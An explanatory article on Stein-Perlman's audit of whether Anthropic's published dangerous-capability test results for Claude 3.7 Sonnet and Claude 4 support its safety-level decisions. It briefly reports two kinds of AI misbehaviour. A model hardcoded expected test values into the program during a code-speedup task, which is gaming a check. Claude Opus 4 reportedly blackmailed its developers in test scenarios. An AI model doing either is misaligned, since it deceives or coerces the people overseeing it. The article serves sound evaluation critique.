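# Zach Stein-Perlman's audit of Anthropic's safety claims for Claude

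## What Anthropic's policy requires and what the site set out to check

AI Safety Claims Analysis is a website that the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman launched in May 2025 to examine whether AI companies' own test results support their claims about the safety of their models. One of the companies it covered was Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. With each major model, Anthropic publishes a system card (or model card), a report that gives the test results and the safety decisions based on them. Those decisions depend on dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help someone cause serious harm, for instance with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Stein-Perlman read the cards for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the two Claude 4 models, and argued that the results mostly did not establish what Anthropic concluded from them. Judging that argument requires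 knowing first what Anthropic had committed to show.

### Thresholds and safety levels

Anthropic set out that commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in September 2023. Anthropic promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. When Stein-Perlman's site opened, version 2.2 was in force (Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2025), effective from 14 May. Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in February 2026, and version 3.4 (Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026) took effect that July, but the cards Stein-Perlman criticised were written under the 2025 system.

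Under that system, Anthropic sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, in advance. A model that reaches a threshold must have the matching AI Safety Level (ASL), a numbered tier of safeguards.

ASL-2 was the default. Under it, Anthropic trains the model to refuse harmful requests, uses automated tools to look for misuse, and keeps its security good enough to stop most opportunistic thieves. The stricter ASL-3 requires the released model to withstand persistent attempts to misuse the dangerous ability in question. It also requires Anthropic to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run) against criminal gangs, terrorist groups and corporate spies, but not against state hackers who target Anthropic specifically. When Anthropic first applied ASL-3, to Claude Opus 4, it added separate language models that check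 inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of material on biological weapons. These filters need extra computation and sometimes block users' legitimate work, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

Version 2.2 had four thresholds and one "checkpoint". CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Name | What the model can do | What follows |
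|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or get hold of such weapons and use them | ASL-3 for both release and security |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially advance the weapons work of a moderately resourced state programme | ASL-4, which Anthropic had yet to define in detail |
| Autonomy checkpoint | Complete, unaided, a wide range of software tasks that take a human expert 2 to 8 hours | Tests for the full AI R&D thresholds begin; Anthropic aims to be at or near ASL-3 security |
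| AI R&D-4 | Do the whole job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher who works remotely | ASL-3 security, plus a written case that Anthropic has dealt with the risks of a model pursuing goals of its own |
| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically speed up the growth of AI capability | At least ASL-4 security |

The weapons thresholds are about uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. For CBRN-3, Anthropic imagines an attacker with money, up to a year and no specialist knowledge. It asks how much more that person could achieve with full access to the model than with the online resources of 2023. Anthropic concedes in a footnote that this comparison is hard to make in practice. It also keeps a more specific list of worrying capabilities but treats it as sensitive, so outsiders checking a CBRN-3 decision have only the general definition. For CBRN-4, Anthropic asks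 whether a team with the skills of newly qualified PhD biologists could, with the model's help, come close to a world-class state bioweapons programme.

Anthropic accepts failure at the checkpoint as enough to rule out both AI R&D thresholds, because a model that cannot do a day's worth of software work presumably cannot replace a researcher. A model that passes may still be far from replacing anyone. AI R&D-5 is the harder threshold to reach. Anthropic estimated that "effective" training compute grew about 35-fold each year between 2018 and 2024, through more computing power (4.2 times a year), better algorithms (2.8 times) and improvements made after training (3 times). The threshold is two years of that growth in one year, or 35², which Anthropic rounds to a thousandfold.

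The policy sets no threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic promised to keep assessing them, before or after a model's release, but did not specify what safeguards a bad result would require.

### Ruling a danger out

The RSP requires Anthropic to show that a model is unlikely to reach a threshold. If it cannot, it must raise the safeguards as though the model had crossed the threshold, even if it has not found the model dangerous. The capability determination is Anthropic's decision on whether a model has reached or may have reached a threshold, and an inconclusive one counts against ASL-2. Anthropic acknowledged that it might spend a substantial period unable to rule out a threshold for models that were not demonstrably close to one. Claude Opus 4 was in this position in May 2025.

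Anthropic must run a full round of tests when a new model has four times the effective compute of the last model fully tested, or when six months' worth of better techniques for using the models have accumulated. It must then map the ways an attacker might use the model and run tests that give "strong evidence that the model does not have the requisite skills". It must also check that a low score comes from the model and not from a fault in the test, and informally forecast whether scores are likely to rise before the next round.

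The most demanding requirement concerns elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and repeated attempts that bring out a model's full ability. Anthropic has to test versions of the model without the training that makes it refuse, and to account for the extra software, further training and expert prompting a realistic attacker could use. If a model is poorly elicited, a low score is weak evidence that it lacks the ability being tested. When Anthropic reviewed the policy's first year in October 2024, it found that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, where the model reasons in steps before it answers, or best-of-N, where testers keep the best of several attempts. Its policy page still includes that review, along with the judgment that the risk of a substantial underestimate was low (Anthropic, 2026).

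The RSP does not set a passing score. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped planning to name its tests in advance and required a reasoned case instead. It argued that fixed tests might miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warranted, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. That seems fair, but it means the thresholds appear in the system cards, next to the results that are supposed to be judged against them. The useful ones are the rule-out threshold, below which Anthropic treats a test score as showing that a danger is absent, and the rule-in threshold, above which it treats the score as showing that the danger is present. A score between the two is inconclusive. A test is saturated once models score too high for it to show that a danger is absent.

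Only people inside Anthropic rule on the evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision, then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on the policy. Anthropic promised to seek comments from outside experts and to commission a yearly third-party review, but specified that the review would look at "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The public gets summaries, and readers had to check for themselves whether the results in a card supported its conclusion.

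### Stein-Perlman and his two websites

Stein-Perlman had been grading AI companies for about a year by then. *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (2024) had comments on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, by 1 May 2024. AI Lab Watch was a scorecard of what companies were doing, and should be doing, to prevent extreme risks. He ran it alone, without funding or institutional backing. He was open about his motive, which was worry that future AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe.

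He rebuilt the scorecard from scratch in 2025. In the July edition of AI Lab Watch, Anthropic came first of seven companies with 27%, ahead of Google DeepMind on 21% and OpenAI on 17%. Anthropic also led with 44% on risk assessment, which covers dangerous capability evaluations, even though he criticized its evaluations in detail. Risk assessment had more weight than any other category and supplied about 12 of Anthropic's 27 points.

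Stein-Perlman wrote on the site, "I endorse the words more than the numbers." When he announced the new version in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (Stein-Perlman, 2025), he said he mostly saw it as a collection of information. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, asked in reply why the page then had so many numbers. Stein-Perlman answered that the numbers were much better than nothing and conveyed real information.

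That announcement bears the date 26 May 2025. The version on his own blog, *I made a new safety scorecard*, introduced AI Safety Claims Analysis alongside the scorecard, which puts the launch of the second site in the last week of May. It was a beta, with more content due in June. He called it "approximately the only analysis of companies' model evals" that he knew of, and hoped to extend it from tests to safeguards. (He has since moved on: Stein-Perlman now lists AI Lab Watch as past work.)

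The plan to extend it reflects a distinction he drew that August between arguing that a model lacks dangerous capabilities and arguing that it is safe despite having them. Stein-Perlman wrote that the companies had relied on the first argument until May 2025. That argument doesn't depend on how good the safeguards are, but it depends entirely on the tests of what the model can do.

### The questions he puts to a card

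Stein-Perlman (2025) made his case most fully on 9 June 2025 in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, which examines OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in turn. He asks the same few questions about each company, though he gives no formal checklist. A hypothetical result shows how these questions work.

Suppose a company gives its new model 50 laboratory protocols, each with one mistake that would ruin the experiment, and asks it to find the mistakes. The model finds 30, or 60%, while human specialists average 40%. The company has set its rule-out threshold at 80%, so it reports that the model is "below the threshold" and needs only basic safeguards.

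Anthropic's claim that the model is "below the threshold" could mean either that the model knows less than an expert, which the figures contradict, or that it knows more than an expert but is still harmless, which would require a different kind of evidence.

If the card reports nine other biology tests and the model does well on six, a reader needs to know which results are load-bearing, meaning that the safety claim depends on them. Stein-Perlman used the same criterion to choose his subject. When a commenter asked about the reports that Claude Opus 4 had blackmailed its developers in test scenarios, he replied that he was writing about capabilities because the companies based their claims on them, and that Anthropic had said its alignment tests were not load-bearing.

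He also wants to know what score would change the company's mind. Readers learn very little from a threshold with no stated consequence. If a model scored 80%, would the company bring in stricter safeguards, or would it declare the test saturated and move to a harder one?

Stein-Perlman presses hardest on how the score relates to real danger. In the example, the company will worry only when its model does twice as well as specialists. A model approaching that level would already seem to give a beginner a good deal of help. There may be an answer, since finding an error on paper is very different from handling a live culture, but the company has to provide it. Companies' results often look strong, and Stein-Perlman found that the companies usually do not explain why such results indicate safety, especially for biological and cyber risks.

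Finally, elicitation can change the score. Suppose that on 6 of the 20 protocols the model failed, it found the mistake but wrote the answer in a form the grading software rejected. Fixing that raises its score to 36 out of 50, or 72%. Allowing three attempts at each protocol raises it to 41, or 82%, which puts the same model over the threshold. Testers write the share of tasks solved at least once in *k* attempts as pass@k, so the model scores 72% at pass@1 and 82% at pass@3. The effect of extra attempts can be large. If a model has an independent chance *p* of solving a task on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, so a 10% chance per attempt becomes about 65% over ten.

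The right *k* depends on the task. A programmer can run three versions of a program and keep the one that works, but a beginner with three conflicting diagnoses of a failed experiment may not know which to believe. In that case, pass@3 would overstate how much the model helps.

Meta concluded from a set of cyber tests that its models were far from dangerous. Other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, and on one set the score rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman accepted that the model was not dangerous but objected that Meta's tests had not shown it. Most of his verdicts on Anthropic also concern the argument in the card, whose conclusion may be true even if the argument is bad.

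### The limits he stated

Stein-Perlman called his examples of poor elicitation "cherry-picked". He said a systematic analysis was impossible because companies keep most of their elicitation private, and that the parts outsiders can see are sometimes good. Later work supports his point about secrecy. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the reports on OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chosen because they were among the most detailed available, with a published reporting standard. A detailed list of elicitation conditions was one of the items less well developed in all three.

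He nonetheless concluded that models' reported capabilities are "substantially—sometimes massively—weaker than their true capabilities". It is believable that they are weaker, since a missing tool or a rejected answer format can hardly raise a score, but a handful of selected cases cannot establish by how much.

One commenter on the post, Noosphere89, argued that the high thresholds Stein-Perlman objected to were probably necessary because tests, unlike real work, don't require long memory or learning on the job. A model could therefore beat experts on a test and still be of little use to an attacker. If so, under-elicitation also matters less. This is a serious point, and some of the companies may well have had it in mind. But Stein-Perlman was asking them to write down this kind of explanation of how scores relate to danger. He thought that part "should be easy", and that better elicitation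 and real accountability would take more effort.

Stein-Perlman's largest doubt, which he raised under his own post, was that maybe "dangerous capability evals don't really matter." He did not expect test results to affect companies' safeguards or their decisions to train and release models very much, partly because he found their safety policies weak or at least vague. He built the site because companies were running and interpreting their tests poorly, some experts knew it, and nobody else had written it up. Anthropic's first use of ASL-3 gives his doubt some support. Anthropic cited Claude Opus 4's stronger test results as the reason it could not rule out the danger, but after launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet it had already decided to put its next most advanced model under stricter protections, even if it had not yet found them necessary.

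## May 2025: the tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's software and research skills

Stein-Perlman's first criticisms of Anthropic concerned Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Anthropic claimed that the model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take a person 2 to 8 hours. The ability to do such tasks was the checkpoint in Anthropic's policy, and a model without it cannot have reached either AI R&D threshold. Stein-Perlman replied that Anthropic had elicited the model's abilities poorly on at least one test and probably more, so the low scores meant little.

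### Anthropic's evidence

In the model's card, Anthropic reported four groups of tests and tied two of them to the 2-to-8-hour claim. One was SWE-bench Verified, in which a model gets a real bug report from a Python project and the relevant code, and writes a fix that unit tests check. Anthropic used the 42 problems that should take an engineer more than an hour. A model passed if it solved more than half of them on average, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 9.65, or 23%. Some of these problems presumably take less than two hours, which helps Anthropic's case, because a model that fails at easier problems should also fail at harder ones.

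The other test asks the model to write a program that removes near-duplicate lines from a file. Anthropic counted a trial as a success if the output scored at least 80% on F1, a measure that penalises both missing and wrong output. Returning the file unchanged scores 67%. If fewer than 20% of trials succeeded, Anthropic would rule out the 2-to-8-hour ability. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 4 of 30 trials, or 13%, which Anthropic described as below the threshold "but close to it". Thirty trials are too few to distinguish 13% from 20% with much confidence, because a model with a true success rate of 20% would get four or fewer successes about a quarter of the time.

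Stein-Perlman wrote that Anthropic had discussed how scores relate to danger for only one test, apparently SWE-bench. He seems to have overlooked the deduplication test, though Anthropic gave no reason for choosing that test's 20% threshold.

The other two groups of tests had no such pass mark. One was an internal set of seven machine learning problems. Anthropic gave only a couple of examples from it because it considered the set relevant to ASL-4. The other group was part of RE-Bench, and Stein-Perlman's main complaint was about this group.

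### The RE-Bench comparison

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do on their own, built RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning research problems. A score of 0 matches the solution the model starts with, and 1 matches an expert's solution, though higher scores are possible. Anthropic ran four of the problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 0.24, and its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new), often called Sonnet 3.6, averaged 0.21. Stein-Perlman pointed out that METR had already got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6 on the same four problems. METR's score for the older model was therefore 0.30 higher than Anthropic's, while the newer model improved on the older one by 0.03 in Anthropic's tests.

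Anthropic wrote in the card that "internal infrastructural differences" made its scores "not directly comparable" to METR's, and that it aimed to reduce the differences in a future release. It did not give METR's figure. Stein-Perlman called this obfuscation. He thought Anthropic should have cited the figure and discussed how much of the gap came from worse elicitation and how much from different scoring. Anthropic probably knew METR's result, since, according to METR's *Evaluation reports*, METR published its report on Sonnet 3.6 on 31 January 2025 and worked in partnership with developers.

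Stein-Perlman had recommended a similar comparison in September 2024, in *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*. If a company's scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps) is secret, he wanted the company to run the same model with the best public scaffolding and compare the scores.

Stein-Perlman admitted in May that METR's reporting seemed complicated and that he had not investigated it. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) explains the method. METR gives a model a set amount of time, which can be split into several runs, and counts only the best one. For DeepSeek-V3, a one-hour score was the better of two half-hour runs, and a four-hour score was the best of eight. METR divided the time differently for other models. Anthropic seems to have averaged its runs instead. Four runs that score 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 average 0.25, but the best of them is 0.6,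 so this difference in scoring alone could produce a gap as large as the one between METR's and Anthropic's results.

Stein-Perlman's Google DeepMind example, which he listed under poor elicitation, also shows that the gap between METR's and Anthropic's scores for Sonnet 3.6 doesn't measure elicitation alone. DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only AI R&D test, then recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. That change raised the score nearly fivefold, while METR's score for Sonnet 3.6 was about two and a half times Anthropic's. When Stein-Perlman repeated the RE-Bench comparison in June, he said in a footnote that he was assuming Anthropic's elicitation was worse, that there might be a fine reason for it, and that Anthropic should explain either way.

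METR's scoring is probably better for this kind of test, because a researcher tuning code can usually measure each version and keep the best one. METR simulated longer human efforts the same way, by taking the best of several people's attempts, and it left out a RE-Bench problem on which models could do well by luck.

Anthropic also described Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 0.24 as "well below human performance", comparing it with the expert solution's score of 1. The experts METR recruited averaged 0.64 after eight hours, so METR's 0.51 for the older model was not far behind them, though this comparison is rough because Anthropic's subset had fewer problems. METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet itself that April. Pulse Augur's *METR finds Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows strong AI R&D capabilities*, an automated news summary, reports that the model matched human experts on part of RE-Bench given enough time, and that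 METR found no dangerous autonomous capabilities.

Anthropic's RE-Bench score was poor evidence for the 2-to-8-hour claim, but the claim was probably still true. METR estimated in March 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an even chance of completing tasks that take a person around 50 minutes, and models generally do worse as tasks get longer.

Stein-Perlman also complained that Anthropic had run one of the problems only four times, even though scores varied a lot between runs. With four runs, changing one result from 0 to 1 raises the average by 0.25, which is more than the model's score. The complaint is fair, but it also applies to METR, whose minimum for most models was also four runs per problem.

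### One attempt or ten

Stein-Perlman criticized Anthropic's use of pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt, for SWE-bench. Anthropic averaged the results of many runs, which reduced the effect of luck but still measured the model on one attempt at a time. It had earlier planned to use pass@10 because it expected that a model with a 10% success rate "can likely be easily improved to achieve a much higher success rate". Stein-Perlman agreed with that reasoning and added that real users often get many attempts or can easily pick the best of several outputs.

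Counting a problem as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds can raise a score a great deal, since a 10% chance per attempt becomes about 65% over ten. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the effect depends on how its successes were spread over the 42 problems. If it had the same 23% chance on each, it would solve about 39 of them at least once in ten attempts. If it always solved the same nine or ten and no others, extra attempts would not raise its score. Anthropic made 20 attempts, so it could have calculated a pass@10 score, but it published only the average.

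Anthropic's best defence is its own definition of the threshold, which requires a model to do a majority of the tasks "reliably", and one success in ten attempts is not reliable. Users may also lack the unit tests used to grade SWE-bench answers, and without them could struggle to tell which of ten fixes works. Stein-Perlman acknowledged that a reasonable person at Anthropic disagreed with him about pass@1, and that he couldn't yet state that person's view to their satisfaction.

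However, Anthropic didn't apply the same rule throughout the card. It gave the model up to 30 attempts on cyber tests. On a problem about speeding up training code, it counted the highest speed the model reached at any point in a run. In one run the model made the code seven times faster, compared with four times for the expert solution, then broke the code and wrote the expected test values into the program.

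In its *System Card* (2025) for the Claude 4 models, Anthropic preferred the average score on one biology test to the best of 30 attempts because an attacker couldn't verify which answers were correct. That reasoning could settle the matter, since it implies that extra attempts should count for more in software, where users can check the code by running it.

### The Claude 4 tests

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and ran a somewhat different set of tests on them. A dash means the card has no result.

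| Test | Anthropic's threshold | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard SWE-bench problems, average solved | More than 21 of 42 | 9.65 | 15.4 | 16.6 |
| Data deduplication, successful trials | 20% | 4 of 30 (13%) | 8 of 29 (28%) | 15 of 46 (33%) |
| RE-Bench, four problems | None (expert solution = 1) | 0.24 | – | – |
| Internal research suite 2 | 0.6 | 0.440 | 0.365 | 0.355 |
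| Researchers who thought the model could replace a junior colleague | Half | – | – | 0 of 4 |

The new card's list of autonomy tests does not include RE-Bench, so Anthropic did not carry out its plan there to make its scores more comparable with METR's. The later card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 has no section for RE-Bench either. The test did not stay difficult for long. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page, which turns METR's run logs into passes and failures, lists success rates of 62% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 97% for Claude Opus 4.6. But in May 2025, RE-Bench was one of the few tests that let outsiders compare Anthropic's elicitation with someone else's.

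Both new models crossed the deduplication threshold, and Anthropic then declared the test saturated. That was reasonable in itself, since solving one programming problem does not prove that a model can do a day's work. SWE-bench was then the only checkpoint test that still provided evidence that the models lacked this ability.

The number of attempts also mattered more for Opus 4 than for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At pass@10, Opus 4 would cross the 50% line if it solved 22 of the problems at least once. It averaged 16.6, so it could fall short only if all its successes came from 21 or fewer problems, which it would have to solve at least about 79% of the time. That's possible, but Opus 4 would probably have crossed the line at pass@10. Anthropic didn't explicitly say whether either model had reached the checkpoint. This made little practical difference for Opus 4, because Anthropic was already introducing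 ASL-3 and ran the harder tests for AI R&D-4 anyway.

Those harder tests included six machine learning problems that Anthropic called load-bearing. Opus 4 made one piece of low-level code about 73 times faster in its best run, but stayed below the threshold on the hardest version of the problem. One of its runs on an easier version of a robot-control problem scored 1.25, above the threshold of 1. It sped up language model training threefold on average, compared with the expert's fourfold speedup. Its compilers for an unfamiliar programming language passed 64% of basic tests and 9% of advanced ones, but Anthropic had required 90%. Most of these results were below the thresholds, some by a wide margin. Anthropic did not say how many of the six problems a model would have to pass before the results could no longer be used to rule out AI R&D-4.

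The elicitation problem is easiest to see in a second set of research tasks, which Anthropic based on its own researchers' past projects and training materials. Anthropic considered failure on these tasks strong evidence that a model had not reached AI R&D-4. Opus 4 scored 0.355, below Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 0.440, although it did better on most of the other research and software tests. Anthropic was still investigating the lower score, and suggested that it might be partly because the prompts and configuration had mainly been tuned for the older model. If so, the score understates what Opus 4 could do. Better prompts might not have raised it to 0.6, but Anthropic released the model before it knew how much of the shortfall was due to the prompts.

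The survey of four researchers is small too, but it is arguably the best evidence in the section. Each of them spent more than two hours trying to get Opus 4 to do their own work, and none thought it could fully replace a junior researcher. If it could, at least one of them would probably have thought so. To rule out this capability, Anthropic also required the median estimate of the productivity boost to be below threefold, but it did not publish that estimate. Such estimates may be unreliable anyway. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), about a later Anthropic report, cites earlier METR research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers from such surveys.

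Anthropic also had unpublished evidence on Opus 4. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risks later in 2025, Anthropic shared with METR internal material it had used to decide that Opus 4 was below the ASL-4 autonomy threshold.

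## June 2025: the biological and cyber claims for Claude 4

In May 2025, Anthropic gave the two Claude 4 models different safety levels based on biological risk. All earlier Claude models had run under ASL-2, according to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*. Claude Opus 4 became the first under ASL-3 because Anthropic could not rule out that it had reached the CBRN-3 threshold. Claude Sonnet 4 stayed under ASL-2 because Anthropic decided that it "has not improved enough in the relevant capabilities" to need stronger protections.

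The claim about Sonnet 4 is harder to support than the one about Opus 4, because Anthropic needed only doubt to put Opus 4 under ASL-3 and did not claim more than that. Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, as saying that Opus 4 was "close enough that we can't rule it out".

In his post of 9 June, Stein-Perlman objected that Anthropic never explained how it had ruled out the danger for Sonnet 4. He said it gave thresholds for many tests but mostly did not explain what they meant or which tests were load-bearing, meaning that its conclusion depended on them. He called two of the thresholds "absurd". He also noted that Anthropic repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, which does not make it safe. He is right that the load-bearing tests are hard to identify, as Anthropic did not use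 that term for any of the biological tests.

(Anthropic ran no chemical, radiological or nuclear tests of its own. It relied on the British and American government AI institutes for chemical risks and on the US National Nuclear Security Administration for the other two.)

### The uplift trial

The first threshold Stein-Perlman called absurd was for an experiment in which Anthropic had outside contractors spend up to two days writing a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group had only basic internet resources, while other groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Each group had 8 to 10 people, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

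The control group averaged 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Anthropic divided each Claude group's average by the control group's and got an uplift of 1.70× for Sonnet 4 and 2.53× for Opus 4. It considered an uplift of 2.8× or less to be acceptable, and 5× or more to be a significant additional risk.

Stein-Perlman did not explain the word "absurd" in the post and referred readers to his website, but the card's own numbers show a problem. Five times 25% is 125%. If plans cannot score above 100%, a group whose plans were all perfect would show an uplift of only 4×, which Anthropic would have had to call inconclusive. Four days after Stein-Perlman's post, Ho and Berg (2025) raised the same issue in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. They added that Anthropic had not stated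 the range of possible scores, so a maximum above 100% remains conceivable.

Anthropic also offered an alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, without defining the term. Ho and Berg suggest that it may be the gain divided by the assisted group's score. In that case it is equivalent to the unreachable fivefold threshold, since a group that scores five times as much as the control group has gained four fifths of its score from the model. If raw uplift is the difference between the two scores, the assisted group would need to score 105%, which is also impossible.

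Anthropic may have carried the 5× figure over from its analysis of real attacks. It wrote that text-based trials are much weaker proxies for real situations, but said it "adopted a similar uplift threshold to be conservative". A fivefold increase makes sense for an attacker whose chance of success rises from 1% to 5%, but not for a test on which people without the model already score 25%.

The mistake, if it was one, probably did not affect the decision on Sonnet 4. The threshold for ruling out the danger was 2.8×, which corresponds to a score of 70% with this control group. Anthropic based that threshold on a threat analysis it did not publish, so readers can't tell why novices who score 70% instead of 25% would pose an acceptable risk.

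Anthropic did not apply the 2.8× threshold strictly. Opus 4, at 2.53×, was below it, but Anthropic judged this "sufficiently close" that it could not rule out the danger. That decision was cautious, and sensible with such small groups, but Anthropic did not say how far below 2.8× a model had to be for it to rule out the danger.

Sonnet 4 was much further below, but its result is less certain than it looks. Anthropic gave the control group's 25% a margin of 13 percentage points either way, without saying what kind. If the control group's true average were 15%, well within that margin, Sonnet 4's 42% would be an uplift of exactly 2.8×. If it were 35%, the uplift would be 1.2×.

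The Sonnet 4 group also used an earlier version of the model that Anthropic said was "likely less capable". Anthropic planned more testing but did not expect it to change the decision. That seems reasonable, since the final version would have had to score 28 points higher to reach 70%, and even Opus 4 scored only 21 points higher than the early Sonnet 4. Still, Anthropic's stated practice was to be conservative by collecting the highest scores from any version of a model, and its only score for Sonnet 4 on the most realistic test was probably too low.

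### The knowledge questions

The other threshold Stein-Perlman called absurd is based on 33 questions that Deloitte staff wrote about biological weapons. Anthropic compared the models' answers with answers that people, including experts with PhDs in the field, gave in the summer of 2024. A model would reach the threshold if it matched or beat the experts on more than 80% of the questions, or at least 27. Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 each beat the experts on 17.

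Anthropic described this result as "well below the threshold of concern". But a model exactly as good as an expert should win about half the time, and 17 of 33 is about half. Ignoring ties and treating the questions as independent, such a model would win 27 or more only about once in 6,000 tries. Anthropic therefore required a model to be clearly better than experts before it counted the result as worrying, although CBRN-3 concerns help for people with an undergraduate degree.

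If knowing the answers is only a small part of making a weapon, as a defender might argue, the test is a poor way to rule out the danger, whatever the score. Anthropic also considered its scoring unreliable because people graded the answers by hand. The test cannot be the reason the two models got different safety levels, since they scored the same. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) had both scored 18.

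### Sonnet 4's other biological results

Stein-Perlman's broader complaint is that Anthropic did not explain how it ruled out the danger for Sonnet 4. The best support for this complaint comes from tests he did not discuss in detail. The table shows the main results for the ASL-3 decision.

| Test | Anthropic's threshold | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | Acceptable at 2.8× or less; significant added risk at 5× or more | 1.70× | 2.53× |
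| Long virology task 1, best of five attempts | Ruled out below 0.50; ruled in above 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Long virology task 2, pass@5 | Ruled out below 0.50; ruled in above 0.80 | 0.635 | 0.720 |
| Weapons knowledge questions | Expert level on at least 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Virology quiz | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| LAB-Bench, four sets of questions | Human level on all four | Nearing human level | At or above human level on three |
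| Expert red-teaming | None; experts wrote a report | Similar to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Substantially higher risk in some areas |

The virology tasks are the clearest problem. Anthropic set a rule-out threshold of 50% and a rule-in threshold of 80%, and wrote that a score between them required "additional evaluation". Both of Sonnet 4's scores are in that range. Anthropic commented that Sonnet 4 "remains below our rule-in threshold", which is true but does not rule out the danger. Anthropic may have regarded the uplift trial and the expert red-teaming as the additional evaluation, but it didn't say so.

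(Opus 4's 0.83 on the first task was above the rule-in threshold, yet Anthropic still had not determined that the model needed ASL-3. It seems to have treated every threshold as one consideration among several.)

Sonnet 4 also crossed the threshold on the virology quiz, which SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, designed to test how well models troubleshoot laboratory work. Anthropic responded that the quiz was saturated, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already beaten the experts. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, because the best score by any model was then only 43.8%. They disagreed partly over the meaning of "saturated", since Anthropic seems to have meant only that the quiz could no longer rule out the danger.

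But calling the quiz saturated does not make the result reassuring. Ho and Berg considered the quiz substantially more informative about real biological risk than LAB-Bench. The experts used for comparison had internet access and answered questions in their own specialities, and Anthropic had promised to treat the threshold as reached if a model matched them. When its models did, the only visible consequence was that Anthropic stopped relying on the quiz.

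Anthropic was less consistent about LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions on practical biology. The Claude 3.7 Sonnet card had called Anthropic's LAB-Bench test saturated and no longer "a valid rule-out evaluation". Stein-Perlman pointed out that the Claude 4 card did not mention this. It again gave a threshold, human-level performance on all four sets of questions, and reported how the models compared. Opus 4 missed that threshold only because it did poorly at interpreting figures. Anthropic also ran the test without search or biology software, which a real user could have. Anthropic may have had a good reason to bring the test back, but a reader of the newer card would not know that it had already rejected the test.

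One automated test favours Anthropic's conclusion. In a SecureBio test of whether models could get around the safety checks of companies that make DNA, no Claude model completed the whole task for any of ten pathogens. But Opus 4 also failed, so the test does not explain the different decisions.

### Comparing each model with the last

The best evidence for treating Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 differently came from human testers. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists spent three days questioning the models and noted substantially increased risk from Opus 4 in some areas. They found Sonnet 4 similar to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and clearly weaker than Opus 4. Several outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 was qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Both models still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers.

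This suggests that Anthropic probably reasoned that Sonnet 4 didn't need ASL-3 because it was only a little better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which hadn't needed it. That is a better argument than the comparison with Opus 4 that Stein-Perlman criticized, but it depends on how well Anthropic had ruled out the danger for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had already beaten the experts on the virology quiz. It also becomes weaker each time Anthropic uses it, because small improvements can add up to a large one.

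Anthropic recognised this problem in its tests for CBRN-4, the threshold for helping state weapons programmes. In one test, a set of "creative biology" questions, Opus 4 averaged 0.45 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 0.41. SecureBio expected human experts to score about 10%. Anthropic warned that comparing each model with its predecessor could have a "frog-boiling effect", and declined to treat the result as strong evidence that Opus 4 was below CBRN-4.

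The rest of the evidence on CBRN-4 was somewhat better. All the models were clearly below the rule-out threshold on four of six computational biology tasks. On the other two, many answers scored above the lower threshold, but Anthropic found that models could get high scores on some tasks by looking up or remembering published results. A bioengineering expert who questioned Opus 4 over two days found that it helped somewhat in at least one area, but no more than a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet without safety training. One expert's assessment is limited evidence, but CBRN-4 is a much higher threshold than CBRN-3, and Stein-Perlman did not dispute Anthropic's conclusion about CBRN-4 in his post.

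### The case for Anthropic

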